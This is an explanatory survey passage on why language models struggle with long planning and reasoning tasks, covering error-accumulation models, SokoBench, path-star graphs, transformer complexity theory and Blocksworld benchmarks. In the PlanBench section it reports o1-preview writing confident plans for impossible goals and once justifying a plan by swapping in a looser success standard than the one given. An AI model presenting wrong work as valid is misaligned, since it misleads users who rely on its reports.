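Miranda's alternative is a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that a text on track leaves it with probability e at each token, and that a text off track returns with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t tokens, then

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e) pₜ + r (1 − pₜ)

In the long run this probability settles at a value p* that the equation leaves unchanged. Putting p* on both sides gives e p* = r (1 − p*), so

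p* = r / (e + r)

For e = 1% and r = 10%, p* is 0.10/0.11, or 91 percent. An average stretch on track lasts 1/e = 100 tokens and an average detour lasts 1/r = 10, so the text is on track for 100 tokens out of every 110. A text that starts on track approaches the long-run value according to

pₜ = p* + (1 − p*)(1 − e − r)ᵗ

If r is zero, p* is zero too, and the expression reduces to LeCun's (1 − e)ᵗ.

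| Tokens | Every token correct | On track at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

Both columns describe the same model, and which one matters depends on the task. If a teacher reads only the last line of a worked sum, it doesn't matter that the model wrote 33 before reaching 43, so the right-hand column applies. If a robot carries out each move as the model writes it, one wrong move may break something however high r is, so the left-hand column applies.

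Many tasks fall in between. If one error in a hundred cannot be corrected, exponential decay returns, but with a half-life of about 7,600 tokens instead of 69. The model also assumes that r stays constant, which is doubtful if a context with many mistakes leads to more mistakes.

Miranda therefore proposes to fit both curves to success rates measured at different lengths, using systems with a verifier that rejects bad steps and lets the program go back and try again. If the recovery curve fits better, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, and there is less reason to abandon autoregressive generation. Training could also help. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026), small transformers learn to find paths through a graph, and some of their training examples contain an invalid move and a label to abort. A program can produce these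 labels easily by checking whether the graph contains the step. An abort doesn't correct the error, but the surrounding software can respond to it by starting again.

### Miscounting in a corridor

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player solves it by moving in the same direction exactly the right number of times, so a correct answer looks like "R, R, R" and so on. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations, and DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B had eight attempts at each. The models could reason at length before answering, but had no tools.

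Accuracy fell consistently once the solution needed more than 25 moves, and in the longest corridors the models failed almost completely. In some attempts, the model repeated the same move or passage of reasoning until it hit the 32,768-token limit.

Monti and colleagues suggest that a model has a small probability p of miscounting at each square, which gives an accuracy of (1 − p) to the power of the corridor's length. This is LeCun's formula applied to squares, but it doesn't fit their description of the results very well. Under the formula, accuracy would fall fastest at the beginning. With p = 2%, it would already be down to 82% at 10 squares and 60% at 25. They describe a plateau followed by a rapid fall, which suggests that the error rate rises with length. GPT-5-mini also had an unexpected peak at around 50 squares, which they tentatively attribute to memorization.

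A second experiment suggests that much of the failure came from misreading the map rather than from slips in writing out the moves. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in a formal planning language, and a conventional planning program, which doesn't make counting errors however long the plan, then worked out the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. The 320 runs produced just seven syntax errors, but many of the descriptions got the corridor's dimensions wrong, so the planner solved a different puzzle. The model did worse on vertical corridors, where every square is on a new line, and Monti and colleagues suspect that the many line breaks are the cause.

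In their preprint, Monti and colleagues took the results to suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The journal version drops this claim about planning and instead describes "non-recoverable error accumulation" when a model writes its answer in a single pass. But the planner experiment shows that errors accumulating during the answer can't be the whole explanation either. Monti and colleagues regard the corridors mainly as a sanity check that may not transfer to richer problems. By 2026, stronger models could write long valid plans in other tests.

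### A first step that the model never learns

LeCun's argument assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task where the model fails to learn this. Their path-star graph has several arms radiating from a central node. The model is given the graph, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and must output the path from the centre to the goal.

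Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms that start from node 4:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine links in random order ("9 1", "10 6", "8 2" and so on), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4 8 2 7. In ordinary training, the model predicts each node of this answer given the correct nodes before it, a procedure researchers call teacher forcing.

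| Path so far | Correct next node | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Work out which of 8, 9 and 5 leads to 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the link that starts with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the link that starts with 2 |

After the first step, the model can ignore the goal and look up the next link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned to look up links, the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, so it learns nothing more from them about the path as a whole. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the first step, and it is ln 3, or about 1.10, for a model that guesses among the three arms.

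The first step is easy to find by working backwards. Node 7 follows 2, node 2 follows 8, and node 8 follows 4, so the first step is to 8. But the model has to do this before it writes anything, and training does not reward it for completing only part of the chain. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue informally that if the solution combines l operations, each from a set of C candidates, the model may have to search through Cˡ combinations, which is 10,000 for ten candidates and four operations. They note exceptions, such as a model that already tends to apply the same operation at every step and so has only ten combinations to try.

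They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of a given shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, an older language model already trained on ordinary text. Path lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Dummy tokens | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
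| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Except on the 20-arm graphs, when it was started on a random arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

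The last two columns show two changes to training. In one, the model writes the path from the goal back to the centre, so that every step has only one possible continuation. In the other, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the correct nodes in the input, and the model has to produce the whole path from the graph alone. With teacherless training, the model learned the nodes near the goal first and worked back to the start, although the training did not specify that order. But the method was unreliable, as GPT-2 Large failed on the two hardest graphs and a small transformer with no earlier training succeeded only on the simplest.

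Dummy-token training worked in some cases, which shows that a transformer can compute the first step before writing any of the path. Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, also did no better than chance with ordinary training. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore blame the training method rather than the transformer.

Compounding errors played almost no part in these failures. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, a small transformer followed arms of up to 40 nodes with very few mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that software that checks the output and backtracks cannot correct such a model, because the model has no good plan for the software to find. That conclusion is too strong for a single star. In the three-arm example, a program that picks arms at random and rejects any path not ending in 7 would need three attempts on average. But if a problem required ten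 three-way guesses in a row and the program could check only the final result, it would need about 59,000 attempts on average. Training a model to abort after an invalid move wouldn't help, because the wrong step from 4 to 9 follows a real link and is therefore valid.

The same difficulty may affect ordinary arithmetic, as with the carry in 17 + 26. In a test on three-digit addition, training with dummy tokens needed fewer examples than ordinary training, and training with the digits written in reverse order needed fewer still. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained on novels would write contrived plot twists because it would learn to explain a twist after the fact but not to prepare for it.

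### How much of the failure comes from the task's format

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a smaller transformer and two million graphs. The model failed to learn the original task in all 11 runs at each graph size. Frydenlund then kept the links of each arm together and in order, and all 11 runs learned the two-arm graph, but only one learned the five-arm graph. When Frydenlund also put the start and goal before the graph, every run succeeded with two to five arms. Every run failed when the links were shuffled again.

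In most language models, each token can attend only to earlier ones. If the goal comes last, the model has to process the graph before the goal is available, and if the links are shuffled, it can still pass information only from earlier links to later ones. Frydenlund proved that a transformer with this restriction can still solve the shuffled task. A transformer without it, trained to fill in masked nodes and shown each graph with more than one goal, learned the shuffled task in nearly every run. So the restriction makes the solution harder to learn, and the training objective is not the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund doubts that the failure extends to tasks that don't require reassembling a graph from shuffled pieces.

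*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) later found several ways to train standard language models to solve the task. Frydenlund concluded that the task is hard because it is so small, with a single decision that training cannot break down into easier ones.

Other researchers have changed the training objective. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a transformer that learns to predict several future tokens at once solves a two-arm star on which next-token prediction fails. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It solved close to 100 percent of the graphs at every size tested, while three methods based on predicting extra tokens did not succeed on all of them. Diffusion language models fill in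 blanks and need not work from left to right. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect results for them on stars with five arms, where an autoregressive transformer got only one in five right. A diffusion model that had to choose the first token of a block from the preceding text alone did no better than guessing.

The path-star graph may also help explain why reasoning models get stuck in loops, as they did in the Sokoban corridors. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) trained a model on example paths that moved toward the goal 70 percent of the time and jumped back to the start 30 percent. Jumping back is easy to learn because it is the same move in every graph. The step toward the goal is harder to learn, and a model that is unsure of it can keep returning to the start.

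### Small transformers that learn to search

Graphs in real problems branch in more than one place. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on more general graphs, whose links run in one direction and never form a loop. The models had to name only the next node on a path from a start to a goal, so they couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat. Removing the cheat doesn't by itself make the task learnable, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's models stayed at chance even when they had to predict only the first node.

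Success depended on the training graphs. Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of only one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. The researchers then generated graphs without shortcuts, with an even mix of lookaheads up to 20. After 883 million examples, a six-layer model solved new graphs of every type almost perfectly. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The even mix may have helped for the same reason as the easy problems in Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, where the model could build on its success close to the goal.

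The researchers changed attention weights one at a time and observed the effects to work out how the trained models search. For each node, the network keeps a set of other nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. In the three-arm example, the first layer could record that 8 leads to 2 and that 2 leads to 7, and the second could combine these to record that 8 leads to 7. The sets can double their reach with every layer after the first, so six layers could in principle cover 32 steps. The trained models merged sets less efficiently, which helps explain why they didn't generalize far beyond the lookaheads in their training. The researchers found this procedure in almost all the examples they analysed from the trained models, but not in an untrained network.

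Saparov and colleagues trained 14 models at each graph size, and the share that learned the task dropped toward zero as the graphs grew. Bigger models were no more reliable. Letting the model write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled with larger graphs. They concluded that standard training will not produce transformers that search robustly, though they allowed that much larger models or a curriculum of gradually harder problems might do so. Their models were tiny, with vectors of only 16 numbers in the main experiments on graph size, so the results are weak evidence about models as large as commercial systems.

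A graph's shape, as well as its size, affects how well transformers learn which nodes are connected. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) tested whether transformers can learn to tell if one node leads to another. They did well on low-dimensional grids, where bigger models learned more easily, but struggled on graphs made of many separate chains. For chain graphs, training on larger graphs helped more than making the model bigger.

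## Theorems on what a transformer can learn to check

The six-layer search network of Saparov and colleagues could look at most 32 steps ahead. Every transformer has a fixed number of layers, which similarly limits what it can compute in a single forward pass. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, makes this limit precise.

### What one forward pass can compute

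A threshold gate adds up its input bits, each with a weight, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set value. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with constant depth, meaning that the longest chain of gates from input to output doesn't grow with the length of the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially. A single gate can decide whether most bits of a string are 1. Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd, takes two levels. In the first level, gate T₁ outputs 1 if the string has at least one 1, T₂ if it has at least two, and so on. The second level computes T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − …, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. For the string 1101, it gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1.

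Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, outline why a forward pass stays within TC0. An attention head outputs a weighted average, and threshold circuits can do the sums and divisions for this in a constant number of levels. The feed-forward network does a fixed amount of work at each position. A transformer therefore corresponds to a circuit whose depth depends on the number of layers but not on the length of the text. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

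Some simple-sounding tasks probably lie outside TC0. Suppose five boxes each hold a different object, and a list of instructions swaps the contents of two boxes at a time. If a standard but unproved conjecture holds, no constant-depth threshold circuit can work out the final arrangement for lists of every length. The same is true of evaluating nested formulas of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. But this limit applies only to one network handling inputs of every length. Some large enough transformer can work out the final arrangement in one pass for lists of up to 30 swaps, so the TC0 limit alone can't explain why a particular model fails at 30.

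A chain of thought removes the limit. If the model writes down the contents of the boxes after each swap, it can handle each swap in a separate forward pass, with only one easy update to make. With enough written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. Theorists proved this by choosing the weights by hand. The result is about expressivity, meaning what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, and it leaves open whether training would find that setting.

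### Deduction without written steps

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured how many layers a transformer needs to reason without writing out the steps. Each problem lists facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a query, and the model must decide whether the query follows. If 0 and 2 are facts, and the rules are "0 and 2 give 4" and "4 gives 3", then proving 3 takes two rounds of applying rules, so the problem has depth 2. An ordinary program solves such problems quickly, but they are among the hardest to split into parallel work, and under the usual assumptions no fixed number of layers can solve them all.

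The training problems had random connections and a depth of up to 6. The table gives the accuracy of direct answers at depth 5, where guessing would score 50%.

| Layers | Random connections, as in training | Hierarchical problems, new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 54% |
| 4 | 84% | 58% |
| 8 | 97% | 69% |

Lengthening the vectors instead of adding layers significantly improved only the four-layer networks. When Vompa and Tammet went up to 128 layers, direct answers on the hierarchical problems caught up with answers that followed a written derivation, but only on problems no deeper than those in training. On deeper problems, the models that wrote out their steps still did better.

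The input format and training data gave the networks a lot of help. Tags marked each token's role in a fact or rule, and tokens in the problem could attend to both earlier and later tokens. The training text also contained a written derivation next to each direct answer. A mask stopped the answer from attending to the derivation, so the derivation could help only by shaping the weights that both used. Training on the derivations still raised direct accuracy on hierarchical problems of up to depth 6 by an average of 19 percentage points.

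In the deeper networks, a probe could increasingly identify which intermediate statements were provable, as expected if the layers were deriving facts round by round. When every rule has a single premise, a network can also take a shortcut by merging "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C", much as Saparov and colleagues' networks merged sets of reachable nodes. With several premises per rule, the number of merged rules can grow extremely fast. Vompa and Tammet could not explain why six rounds of deduction needed so many layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also identifies the number of layers as the main bottleneck when a model doesn't write out its steps.

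### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

Parity is in TC0, yet transformers have great trouble learning it. Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer network on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, so a table of answers would be enough to solve the task. But after training on 65,536 examples, the network got only 50 to 59 percent of them right. One explanation is that parity is extremely sensitive to its input, since flipping any bit flips the answer. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved in 2024 that this sensitivity confines good weight settings to sharp, isolated spots, which gradient descent is unlikely to find.

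Theorists use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to predict which tasks a transformer can learn and extend to longer inputs. At each position, a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, and it can add, subtract and compare the counts. For example, it can check that brackets balance and are never nested more than four deep by testing that the number of opening minus closing brackets is between 0 and 4 at every position and equals 0 at the end. Attention can do this counting by giving all positions equal weight, which yields the fraction that meet the condition. No C-RASP program can compute parity, which means determining whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even.

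Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs on the tasks C-RASP can express. This learner gets every possible input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer, by a fixed measure of complexity, that fits them all perfectly. Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs and is not guaranteed to find the simplest fit.

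The theory still predicts fairly well. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and position encoding (how the network is told where each token is). C-RASP membership correctly predicted the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks, and TC0 membership on 8. Two of the misses were bracket tasks that C-RASP can express but that the networks didn't generalize to longer inputs. The third was a retrieval task that C-RASP can't express, in which the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol after it. Five of the 27 combinations generalized to the full length on this task. C-RASP treats attention as averaging, whereas real attention can pick out positions by their content. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) nevertheless describes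 C-RASP as the most predictive account known.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies only from some training length onward. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program to be learned. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given C-RASP program accepts at least one string. That is impossible because C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide in general whether those have a solution. If the network's numbers have fixed precision, as they do on real hardware, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially with program size. So even a perfect learner given every short example may also need impractically long ones.

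### Counting balls in a bag

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to a task close to goal-directed reasoning. Given a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, the model has to judge whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan ends at the goal.

One of their examples involves putting coloured balls into a bag. An action either adds a colour or removes it. In the first version of the rules, a plan may add red only if the bag has no red, and remove it only if it does, so every legal action changes the state. Counting then settles what is in the bag:

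red = (1 if red was there at the start, otherwise 0) + additions of red − removals of red

The result is 1 if red is in the bag and 0 if it isn't. In the second version, a plan may also add red when it is already there or remove it when it is absent, but these steps change nothing. Starting from an empty bag, two plans can now have the same counts but different results.

| Plan | Additions − removals | Is red in the bag? |
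|---|---|---|
| add, remove, add | 1 | Yes |
| add, add, remove | 1 | No |

The model has to find the last action that affected red, which may be followed by any number of actions on other colours. In C-RASP's model of attention, a position can single out others only within a fixed short distance and must average over the rest, so no C-RASP program can find that action in plans of every length. The retrieval task that Altabaa and colleagues' networks extended also requires finding the most recent occurrence of a symbol. But the task uses only four symbols, so the occurrence is four positions back on average, and success is only weak evidence that a network could find an action a hundred steps earlier.

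A planning domain is a set of rules about what each action requires and does. Sarrof and colleagues proved results for four classes of domain. They also trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200.

| Class of domain | What actions do | Does checking extend to longer plans, in theory? | Result on longer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make statements true | Yes | High accuracy |
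| Well-formed | Change everything they list as an effect | Yes | High accuracy in all three domains tested |
| STRIPS, the standard format | May list effects that already hold | Not in some domains | Accuracy fell with length |
| Conditional effects | Have effects that depend on the current state | Not in some domains | Chance level |

The delete-free case is the easiest because a statement holds if it held at the start or if at least one action has made it true. The results for conditional effects come from Lights Out, a puzzle on a five-by-five grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. Whether a light is on depends on whether the number of presses that affect it is odd, which is parity again. Sarrof and colleagues also wrote a well-formed version with a separate action for each combination of states that a light and its neighbours could be in before the press.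 This version has 512 actions instead of 25, yet the network checked longer plans in it perfectly. The longer action names record what each press changes, so the network can count instead of working out the state.

In many domains, longer plans also involve more objects, including some that never appeared in training. C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, so Sarrof and colleagues extended it to C\*-RASP, which can test whether two positions name the same object even if that object wasn't specified in advance. The four results still hold with this extension. When the researchers varied the number of objects and the length of the plan separately, the networks handled increases in both in the well-formed domains, but got worse as either increased in the STRIPS version of the ball task.

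Many practical planning problems fall on the favourable side of this divide. In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, 70 percent of the domains came with generators that produce only well-formed problems. The negative results concern what transformers can learn rather than what they can represent. Núñez-Molina and colleagues showed in 2025 that transformers whose attention selects exactly one position can represent a procedure for checking STRIPS plans. Finding a plan is generally much harder than checking one, so the theorems don't predict how models score on tests such as Blocksworld that ask them to produce plans.

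### Written steps that still work at greater length

Sarrof and colleagues' theorems cover networks that answer without a chain of thought. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that adding a chain of thought is not always enough for a transformer to generalize to longer inputs, even though written steps let it simulate any computer. If a C-RASP program can produce the whole chain from a finite set of symbols, a constant-depth threshold circuit could have computed the answer directly. So on problems that such circuits can't solve (those outside TC0), the idealized learner will fail at some longer lengths, however long its training examples. The theorem doesn't specify how much longer, so it doesn't rule out success at two or ten times the training length.

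Long chains are difficult because the model has to copy from the right place in a growing text and find the latest value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues deal with the first problem by giving each cell of the Turing machine's tape a unique marker, called a signpost. For the second, they have the chain record each change together with the old value. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the log for its signpost reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The symbol 1 has two arrivals and one departure, which leaves a balance of 1. The symbol 0 was there at the start and has one arrival and two departures, which leaves a balance of 0. The cell therefore holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry, because every recorded change is a real one, as in the well-formed ball task.

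Kraus and colleagues proved that a transformer with an unlimited supply of signposts can learn, in the idealized sense, to simulate any Turing machine at any length. The chain needs four tokens per step of a one-tape machine, plus the output, so a computation of 1,000 steps on 100 symbols would take at most 6,202 tokens. No real model has infinitely many tokens, but a model with a limited context window needs only enough signposts to fill it.

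They tested the idea on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on problems up to length 30 and tested up to length 60. For parity, an ordinary chain writes "even" or "odd" after every bit, while a change log writes a new token only when the parity flips. For the input 0010100, the two chains are E E O O E E E and E O E. The ordinary chain failed on longer strings, but the change log worked at twice the training length. Signposts clearly improved the evaluation of nested formulas. On the five-box swapping task, the model with signposts worked at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved it further. These results are somewhat optimistic, because each is based on the best three of 21 runs, selected partly by performance on longer problems. When the training length rose to 50, only one run generalized on the swapping task.

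Kraus and colleagues then gave similar prompts to three pretrained models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B, using ordinary numbers as signposts. The models generally did better with the numbers, especially on longer problems. In the prompts for nested formulas, however, the numbers also showed what each operator applied to and the order of evaluation, so some of the gain may come from not having to parse the brackets. In another test, the models read a short program and gave the final values of some variables without writing any steps. All three did much better when comments in the program noted each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0".

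### Position encodings, larger models and tools

The guarantees hold for transformers with no position encodings or with absolute ones, which give each position its own vector. Many current language models instead use rotary encodings, which represent relative distance. Kraus and colleagues expect the negative result to hold for these models too, because C-RASP with positional operations can also express networks with rotary encodings. But the negative result depends on the encoding. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2026 that specially designed relative encodings also allow general computation that extends to longer inputs, although nobody has trained a language model with them.

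Large pretrained models behave differently from the small ones in these experiments. Altabaa and colleagues gave most of their tasks to five such models with reasoning switched off. On inputs of up to 128 items, the models succeeded reliably only at checking whether all bits were 1 and whether a graph contained a given link. They failed to determine whether most bits in a long string were 1, a task that small transformers had learned and extended to 256 bits. The basic architecture therefore can't explain this failure, which must have more to do with how developers train the models or divide text into tokens.

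With reasoning turned on, GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken, solved most of the tasks up to 128 items, including parity and checking whether two nodes in a graph are connected. Six of the seven theories compared apply to the graph task, and all six classify it as hard for a single pass. The result shows that a chain of thought can let a trained model do well beyond what it can do in one pass. This is consistent with Kraus and colleagues' theorem, which concerns unlimited lengths.

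The theorems also assume that the model works without outside tools. An ordinary plan validator keeps a list of what is true and updates it after each action, so it can handle redundant additions and conditional effects in plans of any length. A model that can call such a program only needs to describe the problem correctly, though that can be the harder part, as it was for GPT-5-mini in the Sokoban corridors.

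## Blocksworld and other planning tests

Sarrof and colleagues' theorems are about judging a given plan. AI researchers have long used small artificial worlds with exact rules to test the harder job of writing a plan. Each task gives an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, and a program called a validator accepts any plan that obeys the rules and reaches the goal.

### A Blocksworld task and its shortest plan

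In Blocksworld, the best known of these worlds, blocks stand in towers on a table and a hand moves one block at a time. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, describe an example with three towers, listed here from top to bottom:

- b1, b7, b4, b2
- b6, b3
- b5, b8

The model gets only a scrambled list of facts, such as "b7 is on b4", "b8 is on the table" and "b4 is on b2", and has to work out from them how the blocks are stacked into towers.

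Suppose the goal is a tower with b3 at the bottom, b4 on b3 and b8 on b4. For tasks like this, the shortest plan has

C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(g − 1)

actions. The sum runs over the goal blocks, depth(b) is the number of blocks covering block b, and g is the number of goal blocks. One block covers b3, two cover b4 and one covers b8, so C = 2(1 + 2 + 1) + 2(3 − 1) = 12.

| Actions | What happens |
|---|---|
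| 1–2 | Lift b6 off b3 and put it on the table |
| 3–6 | Do the same with b1, then with b7 |
| 7–8 | Lift b4 off b2 and stack it on b3 |
| 9–10 | Lift b5 off b8 and put it on the table |
| 11–12 | Pick up b8 and stack it on b4 |

No plan can be shorter, because six blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The formula applies only if every goal block starts in its own tower and the lowest one is already on the table.

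A cruder strategy that works for any Blocksworld task is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. Here it takes 14 actions because it puts b4 on the table before stacking it on b3. A validator accepts both plans.

### PlanBench and disguised names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022) to track how well language models plan. Its most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. GPT-3 solved no tasks with five blocks, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

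The group also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block that is on another block "craves" it. The rules and solutions stay the same. A further version replaces all these words with random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared earlier models with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about a week after its release.

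| Tasks | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain names | about 35% | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 0.2% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | – | 37.3% |
| Plain names, plans of 20 to 40 steps | – | 23.6% |

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 tasks under every naming scheme, in about a quarter of a second each. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of the disguised tasks, even when the prompt included instructions for translating the words back into block terms.

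The researchers also gave o1-preview 100 tasks with impossible goals, such as having c on d and d on c at once. It recognized 27 percent of them as impossible and wrote a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54 percent. In one case it justified its plan by arguing that a condition had been true at some point during the plan, instead of applying the standard it had been given, which required the goal to hold at the end.

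Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more finely by replacing a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, solved 67.5 percent of the tasks with no names changed, 47.5 percent with half changed and 40 percent with all changed. It always gave a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. The shortest plans were identical throughout, so the difference must come from the wording.

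Newer models get nearly perfect scores on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, averaged 97 percent on four of the benchmark's task sets, two of which were disguised.

### Retrieval, reasoning and outside checkers

Kambhampati attributed the early failures to "approximate retrieval", meaning that language models recall plans for tasks that look familiar and so fail when a task looks unfamiliar, even if its logic is the same. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a model can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own, because it spends the same time on every token however hard the question is. The paper sets chains of thought aside because they change the prompt, so this argument leaves out reasoning models, which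 can write longer chains for harder problems.

The same paper explains why people had credited models with planning. A model may be good at describing what a wedding usually involves but fail to produce a schedule in which no two steps conflict, and a reader who never carries out the plan won't notice the failure.

The retrieval account fits GPT-4, which solved almost none of the tasks once the familiar names were replaced. It also fits a small model in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026). After training on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9 percent of new tasks in those domains but for none of the tasks in two other domains. However, o1-preview still solved half of the disguised tasks, and Valmeekam and colleagues described it as an approximate reasoner instead of a retriever. A drop in accuracy shows that a model uses the familiar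 names, but not that it relies on them alone.

Kambhampati's group proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and one or more outside checkers, called critics, test it. For a formally specified task, the main critic can be VAL, a standard plan validator. If the plan fails, the critics may return only the fact that it is wrong, one error, or all the errors, and the model tries again. Other critics can judge style or a user's preferences, and the group allows these to be language models. Any plan the system finally outputs has passed the validator, so it is correct as long as the validator was given correct rules.

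With VAL as the critic, accuracy rose to 82 percent on Blocksworld and 70 percent on Logistics, a delivery domain, within 15 rounds. If each attempt independently had GPT-4's 35 percent chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8 percent of tasks, so the failures were probably concentrated in tasks where the model kept proposing bad plans. On Mystery Blocksworld the loop reached only about 10 percent, because a validator can only reject wrong plans, not supply right ones.

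Reasoning models do some of this generating and revising in their own chains of thought, which makes them more expensive to run. In Valmeekam and colleagues' test, 100 tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) later found that other methods of using extra computation did as well as o1 for the same money, and that putting o1 inside a larger system improved its results further. In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Kambhampati says of such models' uneven abilities that "it works when it works", and he still holds that they can't guarantee a correct answer.

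### New tasks and the best classical planners

PlanBench's tasks are too small to show how far newer models have come. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps.

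Each model got the formal rules of the domain, the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
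| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

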